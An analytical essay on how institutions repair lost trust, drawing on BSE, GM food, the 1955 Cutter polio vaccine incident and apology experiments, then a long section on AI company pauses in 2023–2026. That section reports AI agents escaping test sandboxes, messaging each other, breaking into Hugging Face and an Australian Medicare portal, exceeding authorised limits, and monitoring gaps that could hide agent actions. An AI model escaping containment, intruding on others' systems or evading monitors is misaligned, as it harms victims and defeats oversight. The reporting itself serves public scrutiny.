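The Eurobarometer surveys, which the European Commission runs in all member states, show a similar pattern. *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2010*, by George Gaskell and colleagues, brings together the results of five surveys. In late 1996, more than six months after Dorrell's announcement, about half of Britons with an opinion supported GM food. By 1999 support had fallen below 40 per cent, and by 2002 it had partly recovered. If BSE had turned people against GM food directly, most of the loss of support should have shown in the first survey. But no comparable survey was done before March 1996, so an earlier fall could have gone unrecorded.

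Other countries make the explanation look even weaker. Greece had not reported a single case of BSE by 1999, but support for GM food there fell from about half to about a fifth between 1996 and 1999. Austria had no BSE either, and fewer than a quarter of people there supported GM food even in 1996. More than a million Austrians signed a petition against genetic engineering in 1997. Portugal had one of the worst BSE epidemics outside Britain but was among the countries most favourable to GM food.

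The technology's perceived purpose seems to have mattered more. Gaskell and his colleagues found in the 1996 survey that people would accept some risk from an application of biotechnology if they thought it useful and morally acceptable. Europeans largely supported medical uses. The first GM crops made farming easier and increased herbicide sales, but gave shoppers no benefit they could see or taste. The tomato paste was cheaper, which may help explain why it sold. American companies also shipped GM soya to Europe mixed with ordinary soya and without labels, so people who objected could not avoid it.

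BSE still mattered in arguments about GM crops. In a study for the European Commission published in 2001, Claire Marris, Brian Wynne and colleagues ran focus groups in five countries and compared them with what officials and companies believed about the public. Many of those officials and companies believed that citizens had stopped trusting regulators because of BSE. Focus group participants instead cited BSE as a typical example of how institutions behave. They expected regulators to play down uncertainty and not to admit mistakes, and thought BSE had confirmed this. Focus groups are too small to show how common these views were, but they suggest why telling people that GM crops had passed the safety tests made so little impression.

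It is also possible that people's views of GM food came before their trust in regulators. Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon's *Trust in Risk Regulation: Cause or Consequence of the Acceptability of GM Food?* (2005) analysed a British survey and found that trust in regulators looked more like an expression of people's general attitude to GM food than a cause of it. Somebody who dislikes GM food on moral grounds will tend to think poorly of an agency that approves it. Neither a more trustworthy agency nor the government's 2003 national debate on GM crops would have changed that person's mind.

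### The Cutter incident

Polio frightened American parents more than almost anything else in the early 1950s. In 1952 alone, it paralysed more than 21,000 people in the United States. In 1954 scientists tested Jonas Salk's vaccine on a huge number of schoolchildren, and more Americans had heard of the trial than could give the president's full name, according to The Saturday Evening Post's *Women's Work* (2025).

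Salk made his polio vaccine by killing the virus with formaldehyde. On 12 April 1955 scientists at the University of Michigan announced that it worked and was safe, and the government licensed it the same day. That month, Gallup found that 84 per cent of Americans planned to have their child vaccinated, according to a Marist Poll history of vaccine opinion.

Some batches of polio vaccine from Cutter Laboratories, a California company, contained live virus. Swedish researchers had already presented evidence that Salk's method did not reliably kill the virus, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*. Regulators could not check every batch, so they relied on manufacturers to test their own vaccine. In 1954 Bernice Eddy, a scientist at the NIH, found that samples from Cutter paralysed monkeys. She told her superiors, who let the vaccination programme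 go ahead.

Cutter recalled its vaccine on 27 April, when doctors had reported only six cases. The next day the Surgeon General set up a surveillance unit in Atlanta to collect reports from every state, and from 1 May the unit regularly sent its figures to state health officers. The Surgeon General's office also gave summaries to the press. On 7 May the Surgeon General recommended that the whole country stop vaccinating. Manufacturers began releasing vaccine again six days later, under stricter safety tests.

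*The Surveillance of Poliomyelitis in the United States in 1955* (Langmuir, Nathanson and Hall, 1955) described how the unit traced polio cases to Cutter's vaccine. Most of the vaccinated children who fell ill did so between 4 and 14 days after their injection, which matched the incubation period of polio. In most of the paralysed children, paralysis began in the injected limb. About a third of all cases involved just two batches. By November the unit had linked 204 cases and 11 deaths to the vaccine, and about three-quarters of the cases involved paralysis. Only 79 of the patients had been vaccinated. Another 105 were members of their families, and 20 had caught the disease in the wider community.

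Later accounts of the Cutter incident give very different totals. Nathanson and Langmuir (1963) report an official count of more than 250, while Fitzpatrick (2006), in a review of the book *The Cutter Incident*, gives 40,000 cases of polio and 200 children left with some paralysis. The larger figure must consist mostly of mild infections, which doctors at the time seldom diagnosed.

The secretary of health, Oveta Culp Hobby, and the director of the NIH, William Sebrell, stepped down. The government expanded its vaccine laboratory and checked manufacturers much more closely. A jury later ordered Cutter to pay damages, although it found the company had not been negligent.

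Officials were less open about a second manufacturer, Wyeth Laboratories. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* says that 37 cases followed Wyeth's vaccine and that officials kept the report on them from the public. This is only partly right, because Langmuir and his colleagues discussed Wyeth in the paper they released to the press in November 1955. They described cases in Pennsylvania and Maryland, admitted that some were unlikely to be coincidence, and reported that laboratories had found no live virus in the suspect batch. But by then the vaccination season was over, and parents had read in June that only Cutter was at fault.

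### Why did parents come back?

Trust seems to have recovered quickly after this accident, even though Slovic's claim that trust is easier to destroy than to create would suggest a long collapse. There was certainly a shock, and by 8 May the *New York Times* was describing "confusion, conflict, and doubt", as the journalist Dave Roos recounts. But WNYC's *Can't Help Falling In Love With A Vaccine* reports that parents "jumped right back in", and the historian David Oshinsky told PharmaLive's *Polio Vaccine Found Safe And Effective 60 Years Ago* that the incident hardly reduced enthusiasm.

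The figures mostly support Oshinsky. By 1957, tens of millions of Americans had received at least one dose, and reported polio cases had fallen from about 29,000 in 1955 to about 5,500. A Gallup survey in January 1957 found strong approval of the vaccine at every level of education, according to *More complicated than I thought, part 3* (2021), a blog post by a sociologist. However, a charity had paid for the survey because too few people were getting vaccinated. Many of those who stayed away were teenagers and young adults, who tended to think of polio as a children's disease. People can approve of a vaccine without getting it, and neither is quite the same as trusting the scientists who made it.

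Fear of polio was probably the main reason parents returned to the vaccine. Refusing it left a child exposed to the disease, and every summer brought new cases. The people who bore the vaccine's risk also stood to benefit from it. None of this applied to British shoppers, who could easily buy chicken instead of beef or leave GM tomato paste on the shelf.

There was soon evidence that the vaccine worked, too. Langmuir and his colleagues reported that in upstate New York, 4.0 in every 100,000 vaccinated children had developed paralytic polio between May and October 1955, compared with 20.9 in every 100,000 unvaccinated children, a difference of about 17. Doctors had given more than four million injections across the country before the suspension, and Cutter's vaccine had caused roughly 150 paralytic cases, or about 4 for every 100,000 injections. This suggests that the programme prevented more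 paralysis than it caused, even counting all the Cutter cases. The comparison is rough because nobody had randomly assigned the New York children to the two groups. But doctors had vaccinated mainly seven- and eight-year-olds that year, and rates of paralytic polio dropped sharply at those ages, which also indicated that the vaccine worked.

The surveillance unit also gave people a reason to think the danger was over. Because investigators could trace nearly all the cases to one company, parents only had to decide whether the government had removed the bad batches and would catch the next ones, not whether vaccines in general were safe. In Canada, both a government laboratory and the manufacturer had tested every batch, and the country kept vaccinating throughout the American suspension without any similar accident.

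Americans' high trust in government at the time also helped. When pollsters first asked in 1958, about three-quarters of Americans trusted the federal government to do what was right most of the time or almost always. Oshinsky thinks Watergate and Vietnam later destroyed much of that trust. An agency that did everything the Surgeon General did in 1955 could not count on the same response today.

Some historians and doctors take a darker view. Roos writes that the incident damaged the reputation of Salk's vaccine and opened the way for Albert Sabin's, which replaced it in the 1960s. But Sabin's vaccine contained weakened live virus, so people who mainly feared live virus in a vaccine would be unlikely to prefer it. It was also cheaper and easier to give, since children could swallow it on a sugar lump. *Vaccine Hesitancy*, a recent review, says that the Cutter incident laid the groundwork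 for distrust of drug companies. That could be true even though parents returned, because they might have trusted Salk and the new government tests while thinking worse of the manufacturers.

### Apology and denial

There are few historical cases, and in each of them many things changed at once. Psychologists have staged small betrayals in the laboratory to try to isolate what people should say after losing someone's trust.

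In the best-known experiments, published as *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (2004), Peter Kim, Donald Ferrin, Cecily Cooper and Kurt Dirks asked students to imagine they were hiring an accountant. The students watched a video of a job interview in which the applicant was accused of understating a client's income on a tax return in a previous job. Some heard that the applicant hadn't known the tax rules, a failure of competence. Others heard that the applicant had done it on purpose to please the client, a failure of integrity. The applicant then either admitted the offence and apologised, or denied it. Afterwards the students rated how much they trusted the applicant and said whether they would give that person responsibility.

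An apology repaired trust better than a denial after an accusation of incompetence, but a denial worked better after an accusation of dishonesty. The researchers think this is because able people sometimes make mistakes, so admitting to one and promising to learn reveals little. But honest people are supposed never to cheat, so admitting to it even once reveals a great deal, and expressing regret cannot make up for it.

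In a second experiment, the researchers added evidence that the applicant was guilty or innocent. People trusted the applicant more after an apology if the evidence showed guilt, and more after a denial if it showed innocence. A guilty person who denies everything therefore risks being trusted less than if they had apologized, because evidence of their guilt may come out later.

Suppose trust ends up at *A* after an apology, at *D* after a denial that nobody disproves, and at *L* after a denial that somebody does. If the chance of exposure is *e*, denial produces more trust on average only when

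*e* < (*D* − *A*) / (*D* − *L*).

If *A* were 3, *D* were 4 and *L* were 1.5 on a seven-point scale, a selfish wrongdoer would do better to deny when the chance of exposure was below 40 per cent. The chance may well be higher in a company where hundreds of employees have seen the evidence and any of them might talk to a reporter. Even if the denial is never exposed, the wrongdoer has gained trust without deserving it.

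Later experiments only partly agree. In 2006 the same four researchers found that an apology for a failure of competence worked better when the person apologising took all the blame, but an apology for a failure of integrity worked better when it put some of the blame on circumstances. Sonja Utz, Uwe Matzat and Chris Snijders (2009) studied sellers in online auctions and found apologies more effective than denials even when the complaint was about honesty. But in *Denial outperforms apology in repairing organizational trust despite strong evidence of guilt*, Matteo Fuoli, Joost van de Weijer and Carita Paradis (2017) reported the opposite for a company accused of an ethical breach. It seems fairly safe to conclude that apology works better than denial after a failure of competence. Whether denial helps after a failure of integrity seems to depend on who is accused and what the audience can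 check.

Actions may matter more than words. In experiments published in 2011, Dirks, Kim, Ferrin and Cooper found that a wrongdoer could restore trust by paying a penalty or accepting monitoring, largely because these steps convinced people that the wrongdoer was repentant. A fine can signal repentance more credibly than words of regret because it costs the wrongdoer money.

### Failed replications and trust in psychology

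Psychologists have also lost credibility. In 2015 a large group of them reported the results of repeating 100 published experiments. Of the originals, 97 per cent had statistically significant results, compared with only 36 per cent of the repetitions. Many psychologists responded with reforms, such as publishing their data and registering their plans before running an experiment. They hoped the reforms would, among other things, preserve the public's trust.

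In *No Replication, No Trust?* (2020), Tobias Wingen, Jana Berkessel and Birte Englich ran five studies on whether low replication rates reduce trust in psychology and whether that trust can be repaired. The first showed that people who thought fewer psychological findings would replicate also trusted psychology less. In the next two, both experiments, people who read that few findings had replicated trusted psychology less than people who read that many had. The third study also told some participants that psychologists had become more transparent. The fourth offered explanations of why a replication can fail, and the fifth told participants that replication rates had since recovered. None of these messages significantly repaired trust.

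The researchers warned that their studies could have missed small effects. An experiment needs about 100 people in each of two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations between them. It needs nearly 1,600 per group to detect a difference of 0.1, which could still matter across a whole population. So these studies are good evidence that a paragraph about reform does not undo the damage, though it could still have a small effect.

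Individual scientists seem to recover trust more easily than a whole discipline. In surveys that included 4,786 American adults, Charles Ebersole, Jordan Axt and Brian Nosek (2016) asked respondents about scientists whose findings had or had not held up. Respondents judged the scientists more by how they did their research and responded to the new evidence than by whether the original result was true. Marlene Altenmüller, Stephan Nuding and Mario Gollwitzer (2021) found that people considered researchers more trustworthy when they criticised their own work and announced that they would change their methods.

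These results are compatible with those of Wingen and his colleagues. A psychologist's admission that her finding failed is evidence of her honesty, but it doesn't make earlier findings more reliable. People who read that most findings fail learn mainly about the quality of the research. It was reasonable for Wingen's participants to trust psychology less after reading about the failures, because a field in which most results do not hold up deserves less trust. It may also be reasonable for them to want more than a sentence about reform before trusting it again.

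Most people never hear of such failures. Niels Mede and colleagues found in a 2021 analysis of German survey data that most Germans did not know about the replication crisis, and that most saw replication attempts as a sign that science checks itself. Supporters of the right-wing party AfD were more inclined to take the crisis as proof that nobody can trust science. An experiment in which everyone reads the bad news therefore measures how people react to it but exaggerates its effect on public opinion.

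### Which repair for which failure

Trust seems easiest to repair after a failure of competence, provided people can see what went wrong. After the Cutter incident, investigators found the bad batches, the government tightened its tests, and parents could watch cases fall. An apology alone would have done little for a parent deciding whether to take a child back to the clinic in June 1955, because she needed to know that the next batch was safe.

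Better tests do much less to reassure people who believe that officials hid something, because those officials usually report the results. After BSE, the more relevant reforms for these people were the public inquiry and an agency that met in public, which let outsiders see for themselves. The Phillips inquiry concluded that the government had not favoured farmers, but for years nobody outside government could have known that. Separating food safety from the farming ministry was therefore worthwhile even if the suspicion of favouritism was unfounded.

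People do not always agree on which kind of failure has occurred. British officials thought they had made an honest mistake about an unfamiliar disease, while many of the public thought officials had misled them. What officials said beforehand is crucial in such a dispute. If they had said in 1990 that beef was probably safe but that they could not yet rule out a danger, the 1996 announcement would still have been terrible news, but it would not have been a betrayal.

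Neither kind of repair helps much when people object to a technology's purpose. Someone who thinks GM crops mainly serve seed companies will not change her mind because a regulator has become more open. AI companies may face all three problems after a single accident. If a company's AI agents break into another firm's computers, as happened in July 2026, engineers can fix the fault and outsiders can check the company's account of it. But a bystander may still ask why she should bear any risk for a product she never wanted. Parents in 1955 had a reason to accept some risk from the polio vaccine, because polio was putting children in hospital.

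The experiments are a poor guide to accidents on this scale. Kim and his colleagues showed students a video of a stranger, and the worst outcome was a bad hire. The students had no history with the applicant, had not lost a child in an accident, and answered within minutes. Nobody has tested whether the gain from an apology lasts a year or survives a second offence. An accountant also speaks for herself, whereas the public hears from an AI company through executives and lawyers, and the researchers who know most about the accident often say nothing in public. In a 2007 study, Ferrin, Kim, Cooper and Dirks found that refusing to comment was a poor choice whatever the accusation. People judged silence as harshly as a denial when the accusation was incompetence, and as harshly as a confession when it was dishonesty.

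## Pauses and accident reports by AI companies, 2023 to 2026

In March 2023 the leading AI companies ignored a request to pause their work. By autumn 2026 two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, had each halted some of their training, mostly after accidents in which their AI agents broke into other organisations' computers. (An agent is a model that carries out long tasks on a computer with little supervision.) According to the signalling argument, how much trust such a halt deserves depends on how much the company gave up, whether it acted before anyone forced it to, whether outsiders could check the halt, and when it happened.

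### The request of 2023

Staff at the Future of Life Institute wrote the 2023 letter with the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several non-profit groups. The other signatories first learned of it when the institute asked them to sign. By 31 March the institute counted more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors among the signatories. It also admitted that the letter had leaked early and that someone had maliciously added the names of people who never signed.

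No major developer announced a pause. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in April that the company was not yet training a successor to GPT-4, but he did not present this as a response to the letter. Elon Musk signed the letter and launched a competing AI company, xAI, less than four months later.

In a YouGov poll of 1,001 American voters for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, 72 per cent wanted to slow AI development and 8 per cent wanted to speed it up, Vox reported that August. Eighty-two per cent did not trust AI companies to regulate themselves. At the time, Altman was arguing that people in liberal democracies should cheer on OpenAI's success rather than that of authoritarian governments.

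Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, still thinks the 2023 request for a pause came too early. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that nobody could have used the extra time well, because the models of that year could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any great extent. He compares studying their dangers to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He may be right about research on the models themselves, but the institute mainly wanted time for the companies to coordinate, which did not require a more capable model. Three years later, Amodei was asking for common safety standards himself.

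### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards required at each level of model capability. Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The promise was better evidence of care than a signature on a letter, because it concerned Anthropic's own work and stated the conditions in advance. But it required little of Anthropic until a model crossed a threshold, and Anthropic set the thresholds, ran the tests and could rewrite the policy.

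In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its promise to pause. Under the new version, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company seems never to have stopped a training run under the old rule.

A careful company could have made this change, because if it pauses alone, less careful competitors may build the same systems first, and the public is no safer. Changing the policy openly was also more honest than quietly breaking it. But Anthropic made the promise when pausing would have meant giving up fairly little and withdrew it when pausing would have meant giving up a great deal, which is the power shift problem that Patell and Guest describe. Anyone who had relied on the promise learned that a company can withdraw a voluntary commitment at about the time it starts to matter.

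Anthropic later offered to slow down if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a programmer's blog post, calls this "a pledge that never has to be kept", arguing that at least one rival will always refuse. The criticism applies to this offer because any one rival can block the slowdown by refusing. It would be unfair to conditional promises in general, since competitors can seldom agree to anything without them.

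### Two breaches and how OpenAI reported them

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit weaknesses in software. Agents got onto the internet despite OpenAI's attempts to keep them off it, left messages for one another and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while looking for answers to the test. About three weeks earlier, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending had got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records.

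| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Breach | 11–13 July | 18 June (19 June in Australia) |
| OpenAI found out | 19–20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI told the victim | By 21 July | 10 September |
| The public heard | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI | Late September, from the Australian prime minister |
| Detailed account | 26 August, from OpenAI and from outside investigators | 23 November, in documents from the Australian government |

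Hugging Face had already announced the break-in when OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July. OpenAI disclosed this the next day. The speed counts in its favour, but OpenAI gave up fairly little by disclosing it, because Hugging Face might have found out anyway.

OpenAI's longer report, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), is better evidence of candour. It admits that an internal team had noticed an agent using the message board and reaching the internet in late May. The people who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not realise how much this mattered. The report also admits that OpenAI had not applied its monitoring system to these tests, and that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. A company that cared only about its image would have wanted to leave these facts out.

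Outsiders might have noticed an omission from OpenAI's accident report, because METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, published their own investigation on the same day. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei's admission about Anthropic's own long safety reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". OpenAI also chose what to include in its accident report, so a second report from outsiders was valuable.

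Some news reports said that an OpenAI agent "went rogue". Philip Torr, an AI safety expert at Oxford, told Scientific American that the model was not malicious and had only done what OpenAI had optimised it to do. Another expert, quoted by the science news service Scimex (2026), was concerned about shifting responsibility away from the institutions behind such systems. That concern is justified here because, although the agents' behaviour was a new kind of technical failure, the warning in May was missed through an ordinary human one, when people at OpenAI did not pass on what they had seen.

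At first, only OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review of old tests and training runs. The company waited another 29 days before emailing an address that the public uses to report security flaws. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, first saw the message about 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard on 19 September.

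OpenAI was responsible for the month of delay before 10 September, but the government caused part of the delay after that. Services Australia's head of information security intended to ask OpenAI to publish nothing without mutual agreement, and ministerial staff worried that the company would publish first.

On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry and said the company had "work to do to rebuild trust". The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) notes that Altman had declined to appear. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, Kwon said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to anyone, but had learned that it was better to inform people even when its information was partial.

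Kwon also agreed that the breach might never have been discovered if OpenAI had not sent the email. This counts in OpenAI's favor, since a company determined to hide the breach could have said nothing. However, OpenAI was by then searching its records under wide scrutiny, and an employee could have revealed the breach. Kwon's apology is the kind that usually works in experiments, if Australians believe the delay was clumsy. Apologies work less reliably for dishonesty, which is what Australians will see if they think OpenAI withheld bad news for a month.

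OpenAI's response to the next breach will be more informative than its apology. Kwon said OpenAI now notifies victims before it fully understands what happened. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reported that the company had told the state government of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours. One prompt report during a scandal is not much of a record, but the state government can confirm when it arrived.

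American law did not require OpenAI to disclose any of this, as Fortune (2026) explained in September in an article about a German wiki that OpenAI's agents had hijacked. The European Union's AI Act does require makers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents to its AI Office within 15 days, and the worst ones within two days. Whatever the Act required in the Medicare case, OpenAI took nearly twice the 15-day limit to tell the Australians. Kwon said the company would support mandatory reporting because it would set clear expectations. Mandatory reporting would also make prompt reports weaker evidence of goodwill, but victims would probably accept that to hear sooner.

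### Halts after the accidents

Immediately after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet tools in its research systems, then restarted this work in stages. It also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and put its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced these measures on 18 August, apparently after the two-week pause had ended, so nobody outside the company could have checked the pause while it lasted.

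OpenAI said the new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing power for the investigation alone had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. By October OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day reviewing old records for similar incidents, and it estimated that its new monitoring used roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitored. The research delays may have cost OpenAI more than any of these sums, but only OpenAI can measure that.

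OpenAI's explanations for the pause are not fully consistent. In August it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", and its announcement gave a second reason, that its forthcoming model Astra might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. In September, though, OpenAI said it had paused after the Hugging Face breach to honour a commitment to slow down when the risk was too high. Outsiders can't tell which reason mattered more, but OpenAI deserves more credit for initiative if it was mainly worried about Astra.

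On 20 September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The company then had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments, and some succeeded by using previously unknown flaws, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

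The public heard about this on 23 October, more than three weeks later. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood had described several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems the day before, after a pilot review. One weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched every weakness affecting the safeguards it was using, but they had not verified the patches.

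OpenAI paused for only eleven days, but it used the time to run relevant tests and then published unflattering results. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* reports that the company also decided to train its most advanced models without live internet access from then on. This restriction may be a better signal than the pause, because it continues to make research harder after press coverage ends. Outsiders would need a way to check that OpenAI keeps to it.

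On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April. It halted its external cybersecurity tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. These halts were similar in cost to OpenAI's and are just as hard to check. Anthropic apparently disclosed the break-ins before any victim did, unlike OpenAI in July, but after a competitor's accident had put every company's tests under suspicion.

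OpenAI probably gave up the most when it shelved a product. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports that in September the company cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns and postponed its plan to sell shares to the public that year. The *Wall Street Journal*, which broke the story, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Meanwhile, OpenAI's competitor Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026).

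OpenAI stopped this release before the model could harm any customer, which is the right time to stop one. However, the decision does not clearly show concern for the public. An agent that exceeds its instructions is a bad product as well as a dangerous one, so a company with no such concern might also have withheld it to avoid angry customers and lawsuits.

### The call for a joint slowdown

In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Amodei used the phrase in his September essay. He wrote that he had changed his mind about slowing down because AI had begun to speed up the development of new AI, and because the Hugging Face breach had convinced him that a more capable group of agents with the same faults could do catastrophic damage. He urged every company to act as if the breach had been its own.

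Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, but he did not propose a halt. His essay set out three steps. The first was to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic committed to this at once, though the commitment did not slow anything down by itself. For the second and third steps, Amodei urged companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian states.

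Altman, who had argued against slowing down in 2023, now agreed. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI in recent weeks. He promised to admit evaluators too. Musk replied "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that this endorsed no particular policy, and that xAI had just raised $20 billion to build faster. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown, and cited Meta's decision to delay its own Muse model over safety and security.

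Zuckerberg's reply makes sense if every company will delay a dangerous model when it has to. Amodei argues that competition makes this unlikely, and Anthropic's withdrawn promise is a good example of the problem he describes.

President Trump refused. Alberto quotes him in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* as saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and adds that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* saw the proposal as an attempt to hold back China. The refusal matters because Amodei thinks some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult without government support. Trump did obtain voluntary safety principles from six companies at the end of September, but CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* notes that the agreement states no consequences for a company that ignores it.

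### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had delayed the start of its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, from November to January. It did not attribute the delay to an accident. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Anthropic wanted to make the model more secure and better aligned with human values, and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it.

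Amodei called the delay of at least six weeks "very substantial", because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead is three months, six weeks is almost half of it. Anthropic will probably lose less time than that, since he acknowledges that smaller research projects have continued and will make up some of it. Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety work and is moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

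The same article describes a rule Anthropic is trying out. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the state of the art, it will not use the model in research meant to make the next one more capable. Amodei wants a law that would make all such companies wait 60 to 90 days, and would let regulators extend the wait.

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the day pretraining begins. The prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October for its sale of shares provides a partial check. In it, Anthropic told investors that it had delayed pretraining by more than a month to protect the model from theft. Because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, the prospectus is better evidence than the essay, and even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic delayed something. The prospectus doesn't show how much work Anthropic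 gave up.

| Act | Cost | Initiative | Could outsiders check? | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2023 | Little for most signatories | High | They had promised nothing | Before any comparable accident |
| Anthropic's promise, 2023–26 | Little until a model crossed a threshold | High | The text, but not the judgement | Withdrawn as the stakes rose |
| OpenAI's August halt | Two weeks of some training, more for the largest run | Low to moderate | Hardly | Announced about a month after the breach |
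| OpenAI's September halt | 11 days | Low | Some weaknesses, but not the repairs | Began at once, end announced late |
| Anthropic's summer halts | Several weeks of some work | Moderate | Hardly | After a competitor's accident |
| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | A major release | Moderate | No | Before customers had the model |
| Amodei's September essay | Access for evaluators | Moderate | Only once evaluators arrive | After the summer's accidents |
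| Anthropic's November delay | At least six weeks of pretraining | Fairly high | Partly, through the prospectus | Disclosed around its share sale |

The companies gave up more in 2026 than the signatories had in 2023, but their actions were not much easier to verify. As long as that remains true, people who distrust the companies' motives have little reason to change their minds.

### The charge of marketing

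Critics say that a company which calls its models dangerous is advertising how powerful they are. Readers may suspect Anthropic of this because Amodei published his essay 11 days after the company began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November, having raised $81.3 billion. The blog Tech Trenches adds that Anthropic had released new versions of its models on 9 November and that its shares rose by about 7 per cent on the morning of the essay. The rise is weak evidence, as the blog admits, because index funds had to buy the shares that day.

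Another complaint is that the companies want regulation to shut out competitors. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, argues that companies able to afford large legal teams would end up writing the rules. Amodei's proposals would cover only companies at or near the most advanced level, so they would hardly burden a firm like Argil, but they could make it harder for a new company to catch up with Anthropic.

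Amodei answers that Anthropic has warned of danger and asked for regulation even when people accused it of hype, "doomerism" or trying to capture the regulators. In October he also wrote that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". This is the right sort of answer because it identifies something the company gave up, but the estimate is Anthropic's own, and the company also had commercial reasons to withhold the model. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute answered the charge of hype by conceding that it might be wrong about how soon very powerful AI would arrive, but arguing that the consequences would be profound if it was right.

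The accidents are better evidence against the charge of hype than the companies' own answers to it. Hugging Face reported the July break-in before OpenAI did, and Australian officials confirmed the weakness in the Medicare portal with their own tests. Because the victims confirmed these dangers independently, nobody can dismiss them as invented for publicity. An accident can still be good advertising, since breaking into a technology company shows that a model is capable. But OpenAI cancelled a model and postponed its own share sale that autumn, which is hard to explain as a sales campaign.

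If Amodei believes that safety requires 60 to 90 days, a cynic can ask why the rule at his own company, Anthropic, is to wait only 14. A defender can reply that Anthropic would lose too much by waiting longer alone, and that Amodei is asking for a law requiring a wait four to six times as long. The law would bind Anthropic too, which makes his request more credible, but Congress had shown little sign of passing one.

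Some readers who share Amodei's worries are impatient with how he presents them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is frustrated that Amodei always opens with AI's great potential and asserts without argument that it will turn out well if everyone does their job. Readers who already suspect a sales pitch will probably notice those passages too.

### Did public opinion move?

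In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in September 2026, 39 per cent of Americans said that AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36 per cent in August and the highest share since the pollsters first asked the question in March. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that the pollsters questioned 1,277 adults and gives a margin of error of three points. If the August sample was about as large, the margin on the change between the two polls is about four points (the square root of 3² + 3²), so the three-point rise could be chance.

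Answers to other questions in the series suggest that most of the worry came before the accidents. In June, a month before the Hugging Face breach, 73 per cent were worried about the increased use of AI, up from 68 per cent in 2023, according to CNA's *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out*. In early October, 62 per cent of registered voters thought AI could get out of control and put the future of humankind at risk. About the same share had thought so in August 2025, before any of the breaches, halts and essays of 2026.

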